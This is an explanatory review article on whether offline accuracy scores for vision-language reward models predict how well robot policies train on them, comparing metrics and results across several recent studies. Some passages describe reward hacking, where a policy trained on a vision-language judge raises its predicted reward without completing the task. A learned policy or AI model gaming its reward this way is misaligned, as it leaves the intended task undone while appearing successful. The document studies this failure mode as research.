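# Whether offline accuracy scores predict how well policies train on vision-language rewards

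## What is a vision-language reward, and how is it scored before any training?

A vision-language reward is a model that takes images or video of an agent, usually a robot, along with a written instruction such as "open the middle drawer", and scores how well the agent has carried out the instruction. Engineers then train the robot's control program to raise that score. Most recent vision-language rewards are built from a vision-language model, a large neural network trained on images and text together that can answer questions about a video.

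Training a robot on a vision-language reward is slow and expensive, so researchers usually test the reward model offline first. They run it on stored recordings whose correct scores they already know and measure how far off it is. Papers on the subject report at least half a dozen of these offline accuracy scores. Two of them can rank the same two models in opposite order on the same recordings, so it is hard to judge whether any of them predicts the trained robot's success rate without first examining what each one measures.

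### Policies, rewards and rollouts

A policy is the program that chooses the agent's actions. At each step it takes inputs, such as camera images and the position of the robot's arm, and outputs an action, such as a small movement of the gripper. A policy's recorded attempt at a task is called a rollout, or episode.

Reinforcement learning improves a policy by trial and error. The policy produces some rollouts, a reward attaches numbers to them, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy so that actions which led to high numbers become more likely. Then the changed policy produces new rollouts and the cycle starts again. Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026), in *RoboReward*, write the aim as finding the policy π with the largest expected total reward:

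V(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

Here rₜ is the reward at step t, and γ, which is at least 0 and less than 1, makes later rewards count for less. The task itself does not appear in the formula. Training favours whatever behaviour collects the most reward, so if the reward is based on a mistaken definition of opening the drawer, the policy will learn the same mistake.

The ground-truth reward is the correct score for an attempt. In a simulator, a short program can compute it from the exact positions of the objects. For example, *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) counts its drawer task as done once the middle drawer has opened at least 54 mm. Outside a simulator, people have to watch and label the attempts, or write a scoring rule by hand and tune it for each task. Lee and colleagues see this labour as a main limit on reinforcement learning in real-world robotics. A vision-language reward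 would remove most of it if its scores were close enough to the ground truth.

### Yes-or-no answers, graded progress and preferences

The simplest vision-language reward is a yes-or-no judgement: a model receives a video and the instruction, and outputs whether the robot completed the task. *OSCAR* (2026) uses GPT-5 this way to grade robot videos, rather than for training. GPT-5 receives the instruction and 32 frames in order, and returns a success flag, a partial-progress score from 0 to 100 and a sentence of explanation. A success flag alone is a weak training signal because it stays at zero until the task is complete, so a policy that rarely succeeds has almost nothing to learn from.

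A progress reward gives partial credit. *Vision Language Models are In-Context Value Learners* (Ma, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) defines progress as a number that runs from 0 at the start of the task to 1 at a frame that satisfies the goal. Frame t of an expert video with T frames gets the value t/T. This saves a great deal of labelling, but the values are only roughly right, since a robot may spend half the video lining up a grasp. Lee and colleagues instead give the whole episode a single score from 1 to 5, partly because people label five levels more consistently than a continuous scale. In their simulation tests, policies trained on learned progress rewards of both kinds did nearly as well as policies trained on the true reward, while those trained on a learned yes-or-no reward did significantly worse.

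A vision-language model can produce a progress score in several ways. Ma and colleagues' method, Generative Value Learning (GVL), prompts the model for a completion percentage for each frame. *TOPReward* (Chen, Harrison and colleagues, 2026) gives the model the video up to time t with a statement that the video completes the instruction, and uses the logarithm of the probability of the answer "True" as the reward. *A Vision-Language-Action-Critic Model for Robotic Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (Zhai, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces VLAC, a model that compares two frames and returns the change in progress between them, which is negative if the robot has undone something.

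Preferences are the third route. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning*, a survey of the field, describe a method named RL-VLM-F, in which an off-the-shelf vision-language model looks at pairs of images and picks the better one for the task. A separate reward model then learns to give numbers that agree with those choices. The usual bridge from choices to numbers is the Bradley–Terry model, which sets the probability that image a beats image b to

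exp(r(a)) / (exp(r(a)) + exp(r(b)))

and adjusts r until these probabilities fit the recorded choices. Vision-language models tend to compare two things more reliably than they assign absolute values, which is the attraction. The cost is that only differences between rewards enter the formula. Adding 10 to every reward changes nothing, so the comparisons alone cannot fix what score a finished task should get.

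Some systems combine these forms of reward. In *Robometer*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) train one model to predict progress, success and preferences between videos. *Large Reward Models* (2026) also covers several forms and tests each separately. Its specialised training raised two rank correlations by 15.3% over the base model, but raised accuracy on task completion only from 69.23% to 69.38%. A good offline result for one form of reward is therefore weak evidence about another, even within a single project.

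### Scores against known answers

The most direct offline test lines up a reward model's scores with the ground-truth reward for the same recordings. Pearson's correlation measures how nearly the two sets of numbers, x and y, fall on a straight line:

r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √[Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² · Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²]

It runs from −1 to 1 and ignores scale and offset, so a model whose every score is two points too high still gets 1. Rank correlations ignore the shape of the relationship as well and look only at order. Kendall's τ, for example, takes all pairs among n items and computes

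τ = (C − D) / (n(n − 1)/2)

where C counts the pairs that the model puts in the right order and D the pairs it reverses. (A variant, τ-b, corrects for ties.)

Kendall and Pearson correlations both need a true score for every item, from simulator state or human annotators, and the two can give different results. On 16 robot tasks with human-drawn progress curves, *VICTR* (2026) reports nearly equal Kendall correlations for two reward models in the familiar setting, 0.80 for TOPReward and 0.79 for Robo-Dopamine. Robo-Dopamine's Pearson correlation is clearly higher, at 0.88 compared with 0.74 for TOPReward.

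Mean absolute error (MAE) is the average distance between predicted and true scores:

MAE = (1/N) Σ |r̂ᵢ − rᵢ|

where r̂ᵢ is the predicted score for episode i and rᵢ the true one. Lower is better. It is the main measure in Lee and colleagues' benchmark, which has 2,831 real-robot episodes with human-verified scores from 1 to 5, and there an MAE below 1 means that predictions are off by less than one level on average. Chen and colleagues compute MAE on frames with progress between 0 and 1, so their figures live on a different scale. A useful reference point for those is a model that answers 0.5 for every frame. If true progress rises evenly from 0 to 1, that model's MAE is 0.25. TOPReward's best result on Chen and colleagues' own benchmark is 0.126, while GVL on a small open model, Molmo2-8B, gets 0.514, about twice the error of the constant answer.

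For yes-or-no rewards the natural measures are precision and recall. A false positive is a failure that the model rewards as a success, and a false negative is a success that it leaves unrewarded. Then

precision = true positives / (true positives + false positives)

recall = true positives / (true positives + false negatives)

Precision is the share of rewarded episodes that actually succeeded, and recall is the share of successful episodes that were rewarded. Measuring them requires recordings of both successes and failures, with correct labels. *Reinforcing VLAs in Task-Agnostic World Models* (2026) uses about 10,000 rollouts from each of four simulated task suites, and prioritizes precision because false positives cause wrong updates during training.

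Precision depends heavily on the share of successes among the recordings. *OSCAR* checked its GPT-5 judge on 50 successful and 50 failed robot clips. The judge matched the human label on 78 of them, recognising 66% of the successes and rejecting 90% of the failures. Of the 38 clips it rewarded, 33 were successes, a precision of 0.87. If a beginner policy succeeded in 10 of 100 attempts, a judge with the same two rates would reward on average 6.6 successes and 9 failures, a precision of 0.42. A balanced test set therefore greatly overstates the precision the judge would have at the start of training, when most attempts fail.

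AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, avoids both the mix problem and the need to choose a cut-off. It is the probability that a randomly chosen success has a higher score than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counted as half:

AUROC = (pairs where the success scores higher + ½ · tied pairs) / (successes × failures)

AUROC is 1 for a model that scores every success above every failure, and 0.5 for one that scores at random. It doesn't depend on the share of successes in the test set, but it does depend on the mix of failures. Luo and colleagues point out that if a fraction λ of the failures are of one kind, the overall AUROC is λA₁ + (1 − λ)A₂, where A₁ is the AUROC against that kind and A₂ the AUROC against the rest. Suppose the robot barely moves in 90% of the failures. A model that always scores these below successes, but does no better than chance at telling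 the other 10% from successes, still has an AUROC of 0.95.

AUROC also doesn't measure how far apart the rewards for success and failure are. On 400 real-robot recordings, *Dream2Reward* (2026) reports nearly equal AUROCs of 0.95 for its own model and 0.93 for Robometer. But with each model's rewards rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the average gap between success and failure was 0.376 for its own model and 0.253 for Robometer.

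### Five episodes, two reward models

These scores can conflict. In a made-up example, two reward models score five episodes whose true scores are 5, 5, 2, 1 and 1 on the five-level scale, so the first two are successes and the other three are failures.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted scores | 4, 4, 3, 2, 2 | 5, 5, 2, 1, 5 |
| MAE (lower is better) | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Pearson correlation | 0.98 | 0.60 |
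| AUROC | 1.0 | 0.83 |
| Precision, if 4 or more counts as success | 1.0 | 0.67 |
| Recall, if 4 or more counts as success | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Model A is off by one point on every episode. Model B is exactly right on four episodes and off by four points on the last, so its average error is lower. But B gives that last episode, a failure, the same score as a success. It ranks four of the six success–failure pairs correctly and ties the other two. Each tie counts as half, so B scores (4 + 1)/6, or 0.83. Training on B would push a policy towards the fifth episode as hard as towards the two successes. Training on A would not, because A scores both successes above every failure.

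How much an error matters depends on how the training algorithm uses the predicted score, so AUROC is not necessarily the better measure. If the training recipe gives reward only for a predicted 5, model A never gives any, so its recall falls to zero and a policy trained on it learns nothing. Model B at least rewards the real successes.

### Scores from the order of frames

All the measures so far need true scores or success labels, and these are scarce. Most large robot datasets consist of successful demonstrations with no progress labels. Ma and colleagues proposed value-order correlation (VOC) to make use of them. The reasoning is that in an expert video the task moves steadily forward, so a good progress model should give later frames higher values. VOC is the rank correlation between the predicted values and the order of the frames. With Spearman's formula and no ties,

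VOC = 1 − 6 Σ dₜ² / (T(T² − 1))

where dₜ is the difference between a frame's place in the video and its place when the frames are sorted by predicted value. If four frames get the values 0.1, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.9, the middle two have changed places, Σdₜ² is 2, and VOC is 0.8. The only data needed are expert videos and their instructions. Ma and colleagues ran it on 1,000 videos from 50 datasets, which would have been out of reach if every test had meant training a policy, and they also report that VOC tracks how much policies gain from their values.

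A low VOC may come from a fault in the model or in the video, so once Ma and colleagues trust a model, they use its VOC to find poor recordings. Their model's VOC averaged 0.74 on RT-1, a dataset of clean human-operated demonstrations, and −0.01 on DROID, where many of the low-scoring videos had bad camera angles or hidden objects. They warn that VOC suits tasks with one natural order of events and may not work for stirring or wiping.

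Other groups have changed the measure. Zhai and colleagues add a test on reversed video: they play the recording backwards, check that the predicted values now fall, and name the result VROC. They combine the two as

VOC-F1 = 2 · VOC · VROC / (VOC + VROC)

and also report the negative rate, the share of frame pairs for which the model finds that progress went backwards. Liang and colleagues keep the name VOC but compute a Pearson correlation with the time step. The difference is not trivial. Predictions of 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 1.0 have a perfect rank correlation with time and a Pearson correlation of about 0.79.

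VOC figures are hard to compare between papers. Chen and colleagues report 0.94 for TOPReward and 0.86 for Robometer on their benchmark, while Liang and colleagues report 0.40 for TOPReward and 0.94 for Robometer on their own out-of-distribution videos. Each group's own method scores higher in its own tests. The change of formula probably doesn't explain the gap, since Chen and colleagues also report a Pearson figure of 0.92 for TOPReward. The videos differ, and the prompts may too. Chen and colleagues found that wrapping their question in a chat format can reduce performance substantially.

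Pairwise frame accuracy tests whether a model ranks moments correctly, without relying on expert videos. In *Revisiting the Learning Objectives of Vision-Language Reward Models*, Roy, Barbeau and colleagues (2025) collected random and clumsy rollouts in a simulator, drew 10,000 pairs of time steps for each task, and labelled which step in each pair had the higher ground-truth reward. The score is the percentage of pairs in which the model gives that step the higher reward, so guessing gets 50%. The test needs simulator state or an equivalent source of true rewards, but it covers the kind of behaviour that an untrained policy produces. Roy and colleagues also report VOC on 50 expert videos per task, and the two scores do not rise and fall together. Their best training method, with several camera views combined, got 67% of pairs right on opening a drawer and 65% on opening a door, but its VOC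 was 0.90 on the drawer and 0.07 on the door.

### The reward that counts frames

A reward model can get a perfect VOC without using the picture or the instruction. If it returns t/T for frame t, its values always rise, so sorting the frames by value leaves their order unchanged, every dₜ is zero, and VOC is exactly 1. This is true for any video, including one in which the robot opens the wrong drawer, drops the cup or stands still. If the ground-truth progress labels are set to t/T, the model also has a perfect Pearson correlation and an MAE of zero.

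A model whose values rise to 1 in every rollout is useless as a reward because it does not distinguish success from failure. Measures that compare whole episodes reveal this flaw. Every success ties with every failure, so AUROC is 0.5 and the average gap between their scores is zero. On reversed video, the model's values still rise when they should fall, so VROC is −1.

Real models drift towards behaving like frame counters. Ma and colleagues found that a vision-language model shown frames in chronological order tends to return steadily rising percentages whatever the video contains, and that the inflated VOC scores no longer separated successes from failures. They therefore shuffled all the frames except the first, so that position carries no information. *RynnValue* (2026) shuffles frames in training for the same reason, and also blocks the model from reading its own earlier values, because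 otherwise it can continue a smooth curve through a failure. One version of VLAC, trained without a large set of human videos, had a VOC of 0.58 on films of human hands and a VROC of −0.41, which means that it still tended to score the films as progress when they were played backwards.

The clearest case comes from Liang and colleagues' tests on RoboFAC, a dataset of robot successes and failures. A general vision-language model that they fine-tuned on this data reached a VOC of 0.73, compared with 0.65 for Robometer without fine-tuning. But Robometer's final scores separated failed and successful runs better, with a Kendall correlation of 0.44 and an average success–failure gap of 0.141, compared with 0.10 and 0.008 for the fine-tuned model. Choosing by VOC would have selected a model that gives failed and successful runs nearly the same final score.

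Chen and colleagues state that VOC alone does not test whether a model follows the instruction. They add a test that scores the same finished video under its own instruction and under plausible wrong ones, then checks that the right instruction gets the highest score. A frame counter fails this test because it gives the video the same score under every instruction.

### What "predicts" can mean

The claim that an offline score predicts policy success can mean at least three things, and people often cite evidence for one to support another.

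Predicting training results may mean ranking reward models correctly. Given several models for the same job, the one with the better offline score should train the better policy. A reliable ranking is enough for a team choosing between models. Lee and colleagues test whether accuracy ranks models this way by training simulated policies on reward models of varying accuracy and comparing the outcomes.

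A much stronger interpretation is that the score predicts a success rate, for example that an MAE of 0.8 means the trained policy will complete the task in 70% of attempts. Ranking reward models correctly isn't enough to predict this. Suppose three reward models produce policies that succeed 20, 22 and 24% of the time. An offline score could put all three in the right order without showing whether a fourth would reach 26% or 80%. The success rate also depends on factors outside the reward model. Zhang and colleagues list exploration, policy design, how the experimenters reset the scene, and the physics of the environment.

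The last reading is a warning that one particular reward is open to reward hacking, where a policy earns high predicted reward without doing the task. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), a policy trained on a vision-language model's yes-or-no scores for a nut-assembly task earned more and more predicted reward but never completed the task. A useful warning would come before training and identify behaviour that the policy can reach and that the reward scores too highly. It need not rank the reward against others or estimate the policy's success rate. Expert videos contain very little of that behaviour, so Luo and colleagues look for it in rollouts of the policy they are about to train.

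## Do reward models that judge success more accurately train better policies?

Studies that train policies on several reward models mostly find that a much more accurate reward model produces a better policy. They provide weaker evidence for choosing between two models with similar scores, or for expecting a ranking from one benchmark to hold in another simulator or on another robot.

### CLIP models of different sizes

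An early test comes from Baumli, Baveja and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards*. They made rewards out of CLIP, a family of models that turn images and captions into vectors, which point in similar directions when the caption fits the image. For an image o and a goal l, they computed

p = exp(f(o)·g(l)/τ) / Σ exp(f(o)·g(l′)/τ)

where f(o) and g(l) are the vectors for the image and the goal, the sum runs over all the goals in the task set, and τ controls how far the best match stands out from the others. The reward is 1 if p exceeds a threshold β, and 0 otherwise. The first reward of 1 also ends the attempt, so a false positive stops the agent before it can finish the task.

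The offline test used a fixed set of recordings from Playhouse, a simulated home in which an agent finds, lifts and places objects. A low β rewards more of the true successes but also more failures, so varying β gives each model a curve of precision against recall. Among models with 200 million to 1.4 billion parameters, the larger ones had better curves. Baumli and colleagues then trained agents from scratch with CLIP's reward as the only signal. The models with better curves produced agents that earned more true reward on held-out tasks.

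They also checked for reward hacking, where true reward falls while predicted reward keeps rising, and found none within the training budget. CLIP's mistakes left a steady gap between predicted and true reward, but the two rose together.

This is encouraging, but it compares only two sets of curves, from one family of models that differ mainly in size. A larger CLIP model is probably better in many ways, so the experiment can't show that precision and recall were the right things to measure. In a side experiment on an emulated Android phone, the researchers varied only the wording of the goal, and more descriptive, specific wording produced better agents. An offline score therefore applies to a model and its prompt together, and may not hold if the wording changes.

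### One reward model at several stages of training

Lee and colleagues quantified the relationship on Lift, Can and Square, three simulated robot-arm tasks from Robomimic. They started with a diffusion policy that had already learned from demonstrations. Such a policy produces each action by gradually refining random noise, and the training algorithm, DSRL, improves it by changing the noise it starts from.

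For the rewards, they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL, an open vision-language model, to predict progress on a scale from 1 to 5, and saved copies at different stages of the fine-tuning. They measured the mean absolute error (MAE) of the original model and each copy on held-out Robomimic episodes, then used each model's rewards to train policies until the policies stopped improving. The correlation between reward accuracy and policy success was 0.83.

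A correlation of 0.83 means that a straight line through the points accounts for about 69% of the variation in policy success (0.83² ≈ 0.69). That's a strong relationship, but the design makes it easy to obtain because all the reward models are the same network at different stages of fine-tuning. As fine-tuning continues, a network usually makes fewer false positives and false negatives and ranks episodes better. Almost any sensible offline score would therefore have improved along with policy success, so the result doesn't show that MAE predicts it better than other scores would. The comparison also includes the model before any fine-tuning, which probably makes the range of accuracy much wider than a team would see when choosing between two serious candidates.

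The number of independent comparisons also matters. Even with a dozen independent points, a correlation of 0.83 would still have a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.49 to 0.95, and successive copies of one network are not independent.

Lee and colleagues found that a learned yes-or-no reward trains worse than a learned progress reward. In that comparison, which averaged three training runs, policies learned quickly from the true reward, which was also yes-or-no. So the yes-or-no form can't be the whole problem, and the learned version's mistakes must have done much of the harm. A likely reason is that a mistake in a yes-or-no reward always flips it completely, while a mistake in a five-level score is often only one level. If so, a reward's error rate is also little help in predicting how it would compare in training with a reward of another type.

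### What RoboRewardBench counts as accurate

Lee and colleagues ranked 22 vision-language models by MAE on RoboRewardBench, their real-robot benchmark. The models include their own RoboReward 4B and RoboReward 8B, which they fine-tuned from the Qwen3-VL models with 4 and 8 billion parameters.

Most of the source recordings show successful demonstrations, so the researchers had to create failures. One method keeps the video and changes the instruction. A video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot counts as partial progress if the instruction is to put the pepper on a shelf, and as no success if the instruction is to clean the pot. The other method cuts a successful video short. Only one of the benchmark's 23 subsets, RoboArena, contains natural failures, which come from policies that human evaluators watched and scored.

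The overall score weights every subset equally, so 19 clips of a wheelchair robot count as much as 1,000 RoboArena episodes. Some models' ranks change considerably between subsets, as the table below shows. Berkeley Bridge is the subset recorded on a WidowX, the type of arm that Lee and colleagues later used to train policies.

| Model | Overall rank | Overall MAE | RoboArena | Berkeley Bridge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
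| RoboReward 8B | 1 | 0.665 | 0.768 | 0.770 |
| GPT-5 mini | 2 | 0.691 | 0.862 | 0.530 |
| GPT-5 | 3 | 0.811 | 1.028 | 0.790 |
| RoboReward 4B | 4 | 0.845 | 0.806 | 0.910 |
| Qwen3-VL Instruct 8B | 7 | 0.892 | 0.847 | 0.980 |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 11 | 0.906 | 1.002 | 1.000 |

GPT-5 mini's second place needs some caution because it helped make the test. It described the videos, drafted the plans for the altered instructions and checked the labels, and examples that failed its check were removed. The human verifiers who made the final decision could also see its reasoning. On RoboArena, where people gave the scores, GPT-5 mini ranks fifth.

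The 4B model's overall score depends heavily on training with manufactured failures. When Lee and colleagues trained the model without them, its overall MAE rose from 0.845 to 1.450, which would put it near the bottom of the ranking. Its MAE on RoboArena barely changed, from 0.806 to 0.797. A policy in training produces natural failures at the instruction it was given, which suggests that RoboArena is the better guide and that the two versions would train policies about equally well. But RoboArena covers only one type of robot, and the manufactured failures may teach a model to use the instruction. Lee and colleagues didn't train a policy on either version, so it isn't known whether one would train better policies than the other.

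The ranking of reward models can also change between benchmarks. RoboReward 8B clearly beats RoboReward 4B on RoboRewardBench, but RoboReward 4B is slightly ahead on a test by Liang and colleagues that compares failed, suboptimal and successful attempts. The Kendall correlation with the correct order was 0.50 for RoboReward 4B, 0.47 for RoboReward 8B and 0.66 for Liang and colleagues' own model, Robometer.

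### Two reward models on a real arm

Lee and colleagues then trained policies on a real WidowX arm to move a toy monkey onto a towel and to pull out a drawer. The starting policy had learned from demonstrations on the same type of arm. Each training run lasted 6,000 steps, with at most 70 steps per attempt, so the policy made at least 86 attempts. It received one reward at the end of each attempt, either from a person, from RoboReward 8B, or from Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google DeepMind model specially trained for robotics. The person gave 1 for success and 0 for failure, while the models gave scores from 1 to 5.

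They tested each finished policy 20 times per task. With so few trials, chance alone can move a success rate a long way. The Wilson interval gives the range of underlying success rates that fit an observed share p out of n trials:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

With z = 1.96 this is a 95% interval. Applied to the robot results, it gives the ranges in brackets.

| Reward used in training | Monkey onto towel | Open drawer |
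|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 5% (1–24%) | 10% (3–30%) |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% (3–30%) | 45% (26–66%) |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% (30–70%) | 80% (58–92%) |
| Human | 75% (53–89%) | 90% (70–97%) |

The gap between the policies trained with the two reward models is probably real. If the policies were equally good, a gap at least this wide would occur about 1.4% of the time on the monkey task and 4.8% on the drawer task, by Fisher's exact test. The gap between RoboReward 8B and human rewards is much less certain, because equally good policies would differ by at least that much about 19% of the time on the monkey task and 66% on the drawer task. So we can't tell from these trials how close RoboReward 8B comes to a human judge. These percentages also account only for chance in testing the finished policies. A second training run with the same reward might have produced a better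 or worse policy.

Lee and colleagues describe the improvement on the drawer task with Gemini's rewards as minimal, which seems too harsh. Success rose from 2 in 20 to 9 in 20, and chance would produce a gap that wide only about 3% of the time. Gemini ranked in the middle of the reward models, but training with its rewards helped a good deal on one task and hardly at all on the other, a difference that a single overall MAE doesn't show.

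Examples of Gemini's mistakes suggest why. In one rollout, the gripper slipped off beside the handle and the drawer stayed shut, but the model gave 5 out of 5. In another, the drawer opened and the model gave 2. When asked to describe the first video, the model wrote that the fingers had closed around the handle and the arm had pulled the box. It had identified the objects correctly but described the usual outcome instead of what happened in the video.

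Lee and colleagues note that the two models rank in the same order in robot training as on RoboRewardBench, but this is only one pair of models. An offline score unrelated to training would order a pair correctly half the time. The second task adds less evidence than an independent test would, because both tasks use the same models, arm and algorithm. RoboReward 8B was also trained on 3,826 episodes from the Bridge dataset, so familiarity with this arm may explain part of its advantage.

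### The models in between

The robot experiment did not include the models ranked 2 to 10 on RoboRewardBench. GPT-5 mini would have been the most informative addition. Its overall MAE is almost the same as RoboReward 8B's, which would predict policies of about equal quality. But on the Bridge recordings it has the lowest error of all 22 models, 0.530 compared with 0.770 for RoboReward 8B, which would predict a clear win for GPT-5 mini on this arm. Training policies with both reward models would show which offline number to trust, but detecting a difference between true success rates of 80% and 90% with the usual 80% power would take about 200 trials of each policy.

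One model in this middle group, the seventh-ranked Qwen3-VL Instruct 8B, served as a reward for training policies in *Large Reward Models* and *Reinforcing VLAs in Task-Agnostic World Models*. Both papers report offline scores and policy results for more than one reward, but neither uses RoboRewardBench.

### Three types of reward in ManiSkill3

*Large Reward Models* fine-tunes Qwen3-VL 8B separately for three types of reward: a progress score for a frame, a yes-or-no judgement of whether the task is complete, and a comparison that picks which of two frames is closer to the goal. The researchers used each as the only reward when training policies in the ManiSkill3 robot simulator with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. They queried the reward model every ten steps and reused the latest answer in between. They repeated the policy training with the original Qwen3-VL and the same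 prompts, so each type of reward can be compared before and after fine-tuning.

| Type of reward | Offline measure | Offline result, before → after | Policy success, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress | MAE (lower is better) | 0.378 → 0.302 | 54.4% → 58.9% |
| Comparison | Kendall's τ | 0.257 → 0.296 | 53.3% → 56.6% |
| Completion | Accuracy | 69.2% → 69.4% | 57.6% → 57.0% |

The policy improved where fine-tuning raised the offline score and hardly changed where the score stayed the same. This is some of the better evidence that offline gains carry over to policy training, because the base model, prompts and training algorithm stay fixed within each row. The main weakness is that each figure comes from a single trained policy, evaluated with five random seeds. Results vary by around one to three percentage points between those seeds, which doesn't include variation between training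 runs.

Training on the simulator's true reward also raised the success rate by only about five points, from 55.6% for the starting policy, which had learned from demonstrations, to 60.7%. Even a large difference in reward quality is therefore hard to detect in this setting. The policy trained on the best learned reward, fine-tuned progress, ended 3.3 points above the starting policy. If the five evaluation scores for each policy are independent, the 95% interval for that gain runs from slightly below zero to about 7 points.

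Comparing reward models of different types is harder. The researchers ran the fine-tuned progress and completion models on 80 rollouts and compared their outputs with simulator state. On rollouts from the starting policy, AUROC was 0.874 for progress and 0.660 for completion. Progress also trained the better policy, but only by 1.9 points, a small difference that the AUROC scores did not predict. Before fine-tuning, completion trained the better policy, which fits poorly with Lee and colleagues' finding that learned yes-or-no rewards train worse.

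AUROC also changed with the policy. The same two reward models scored higher, at 0.950 and 0.795, on rollouts collected after reinforcement learning, because the improved policies reached successful states more often and the frames were easier to judge. A team forecasting a training run has only rollouts from before the run, so the lower scores from before training are the fair ones to use.

The fine-tuned progress model trained the best policy of all the learned rewards in the study, despite its MAE of 0.302. A constant answer of 0.5 would have a lower MAE, about 0.27, if the eleven possible labels (0 to 1 in steps of 0.1) were equally common in the test set, yet a constant reward can't teach a policy anything. Rejecting every model with a higher MAE than a constant answer would therefore have excluded the fine-tuned model. Part of its measured error may come from the labels, which are based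 on a frame's position in the video.

### The benchmark leader in another simulator

*Large Reward Models* also trained policies on three progress rewards from other groups, under the same PPO settings. The policy trained with Robometer reached 57.4%, the one with RoboReward 8B 53.4%, and the one with TOPReward 51.1%. RoboReward 8B has the lowest error of these models on RoboRewardBench, yet its policy finished about two points below the policy trained without reinforcement learning.

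The comparison with Qwen3-VL 8B is more informative because RoboReward 8B is a fine-tuned version of that model. Fine-tuning cut MAE on RoboRewardBench by a quarter, from 0.892 to 0.665, but brought no visible gain in policy training in ManiSkill3. As a progress reward there, Qwen3-VL 8B trained a policy to 54.4%, one point above RoboReward 8B, a difference well within the evaluation scatter.

There are reasons to be cautious about this result. Lee and colleagues trained RoboReward to score a whole episode at its end and used it that way on their robot. In ManiSkill3, it had to give a score every ten steps, mostly for attempts still in progress. It also had to score simulated images after training on videos of real robots. And the group that ran the comparison included its own reward model, which performed best. Still, such differences in timing and images are ordinary when people choose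 a reward model from a benchmark and use it in their own project. MAE on complete real-robot episodes doesn't seem to reliably predict how well a model scores progress on incomplete simulated ones.

The study's real-robot results are similarly uneven across tasks. The researchers used progress scores to select from 60 recorded rollouts per task and trained the policy to imitate the higher-scoring ones. They then tested each policy 60 times per task. Across four tasks, policies trained with the fine-tuned model's scores succeeded in 65% of trials, compared with 48% for the original Qwen3-VL and 34% for the starting policy. The model with the lower MAE therefore did better overall, but the original model did slightly better on pulling a tissue from a box, at 95% compared with 88%. On opening a drawer, training with the original model's scores cut success from 47% to 18%, while training with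 the fine-tuned model's scores raised it to 62%. The pooled MAEs, 0.378 for the original model and 0.302 for the fine-tuned one, don't show which task would go wrong.

### Precision and recall in a world model

*Reinforcing VLAs in Task-Agnostic World Models* trains policies inside a world model, a video generator that predicts what the camera would show after each robot action. A vision-language model assigns a yes-or-no reward based on the generated video. The policy is a vision-language-action model (VLA), a network that turns images and an instruction into robot actions. After training, the researchers tested it in the actual simulator, LIBERO, on four groups of ten tasks: Spatial, Object, Goal and Long.

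The researchers compared three rewards. The first was Qwen3-VL with no extra training, in its 8B version for Spatial and Object and its 32B version for Goal and Long. The second was Robometer, which they treated as an upper bound and whose training data included LIBERO. The third was a small video classifier that they fine-tuned on one demonstration per task.

The classifier performed poorly both offline and in training. The researchers left it out of their large offline evaluation because its results were so low and it was too slow. In a world model that had no data from the target tasks, reinforcement learning with the classifier as the reward lowered the policies' average success rate from 43.4% to 31.7%. An offline check would have revealed the problem without the training run.

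The other two rewards are closer. On real simulator rollouts, the study reports precision, recall and F1, which combines the two as

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

Both models were accurate on Object, with an F1 of 91.2% for Qwen3-VL and 94.6% for Robometer, but poor on Goal. There, Qwen3-VL had a precision of 61.1% and a recall of 24.5%, for an F1 of 35.0%, while Robometer had a precision of 27.5% and a recall of 8.9%, for an F1 of 13.4%. On Spatial and Long, Qwen3-VL stayed accurate, but Robometer's accuracy dropped, and the researchers could not explain the drop.

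The table compares these results with policy success. The "frozen" world model had no data from the target tasks, while the "adapted" one had ten demonstrations from each group. All figures are for training without the study's extra filter against unreliable video.

| Task group | Better F1 offline | Before RL | Frozen: Qwen3-VL | Frozen: Robometer | Adapted: Qwen3-VL | Adapted: Robometer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
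| Spatial | Qwen3-VL | 54.6% | 64.0% | 68.4% | 72.4% | 73.0% |
| Object | Robometer | 46.4% | 46.0% | 50.0% | 56.4% | 64.8% |
| Goal | Qwen3-VL | 52.2% | 56.8% | 61.8% | 58.2% | 53.2% |
| Long | Qwen3-VL | 20.2% | 30.8% | 22.0% | 30.8% | 21.8% |

The reward model with the better F1 trained the better policy in five of the eight comparisons, which is hardly more than chance. But each success rate comes from 500 attempts, so two policies need to differ by about 6 points before the gap exceeds the noise in testing. Only three comparisons differ by that much (Object in the adapted world model, and Long in both world models), and the reward model with the better F1 trained the better policy in all three. The three comparisons that went the other way, two on Spatial and one on Goal, had gaps of 5 points or less. The study therefore supports offline accuracy more than the raw count suggests, though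 it again can't separate the effect of the reward from random variation between training runs.

The Goal results remain strange. If more than 27.5% of the Goal recordings were successes, a precision of 27.5% means that Robometer rewarded failures at a higher rate than successes. A policy trained on such a reward should get worse, but in the frozen world model it improved from 52.2% to 61.8%. The offline figures come from real simulator video, while in training the reward model scored generated video. It may behave differently on the two, in which case the offline precision doesn't show how accurate the reward was during training.

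Accuracy also poorly predicted which task groups would improve. With Qwen3-VL as the reward in the frozen world model, the Object group had an F1 of 91.2% but its policy did not improve, while the Goal group had an F1 of 35.0% and gained 4.6 points. The likely cause is the quality of the generated video, which was far worse for Object than for any other group because the objects were new to the world model. Training the world model on ten demonstrations' worth of extra data, with the reward unchanged, turned Object's 0.4-point loss into a 10-point gain.

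## Does ordering frames correctly, or correlating with the true reward, forecast success?

In most of the experiments that measured both offline accuracy and policy success, the reward model that ordered recordings best, or correlated best with the true reward, also trained the best policy. But each experiment compared only a few reward models, and a gain in the offline score poorly predicted how much policy success would rise.

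### CartPole and MountainCar

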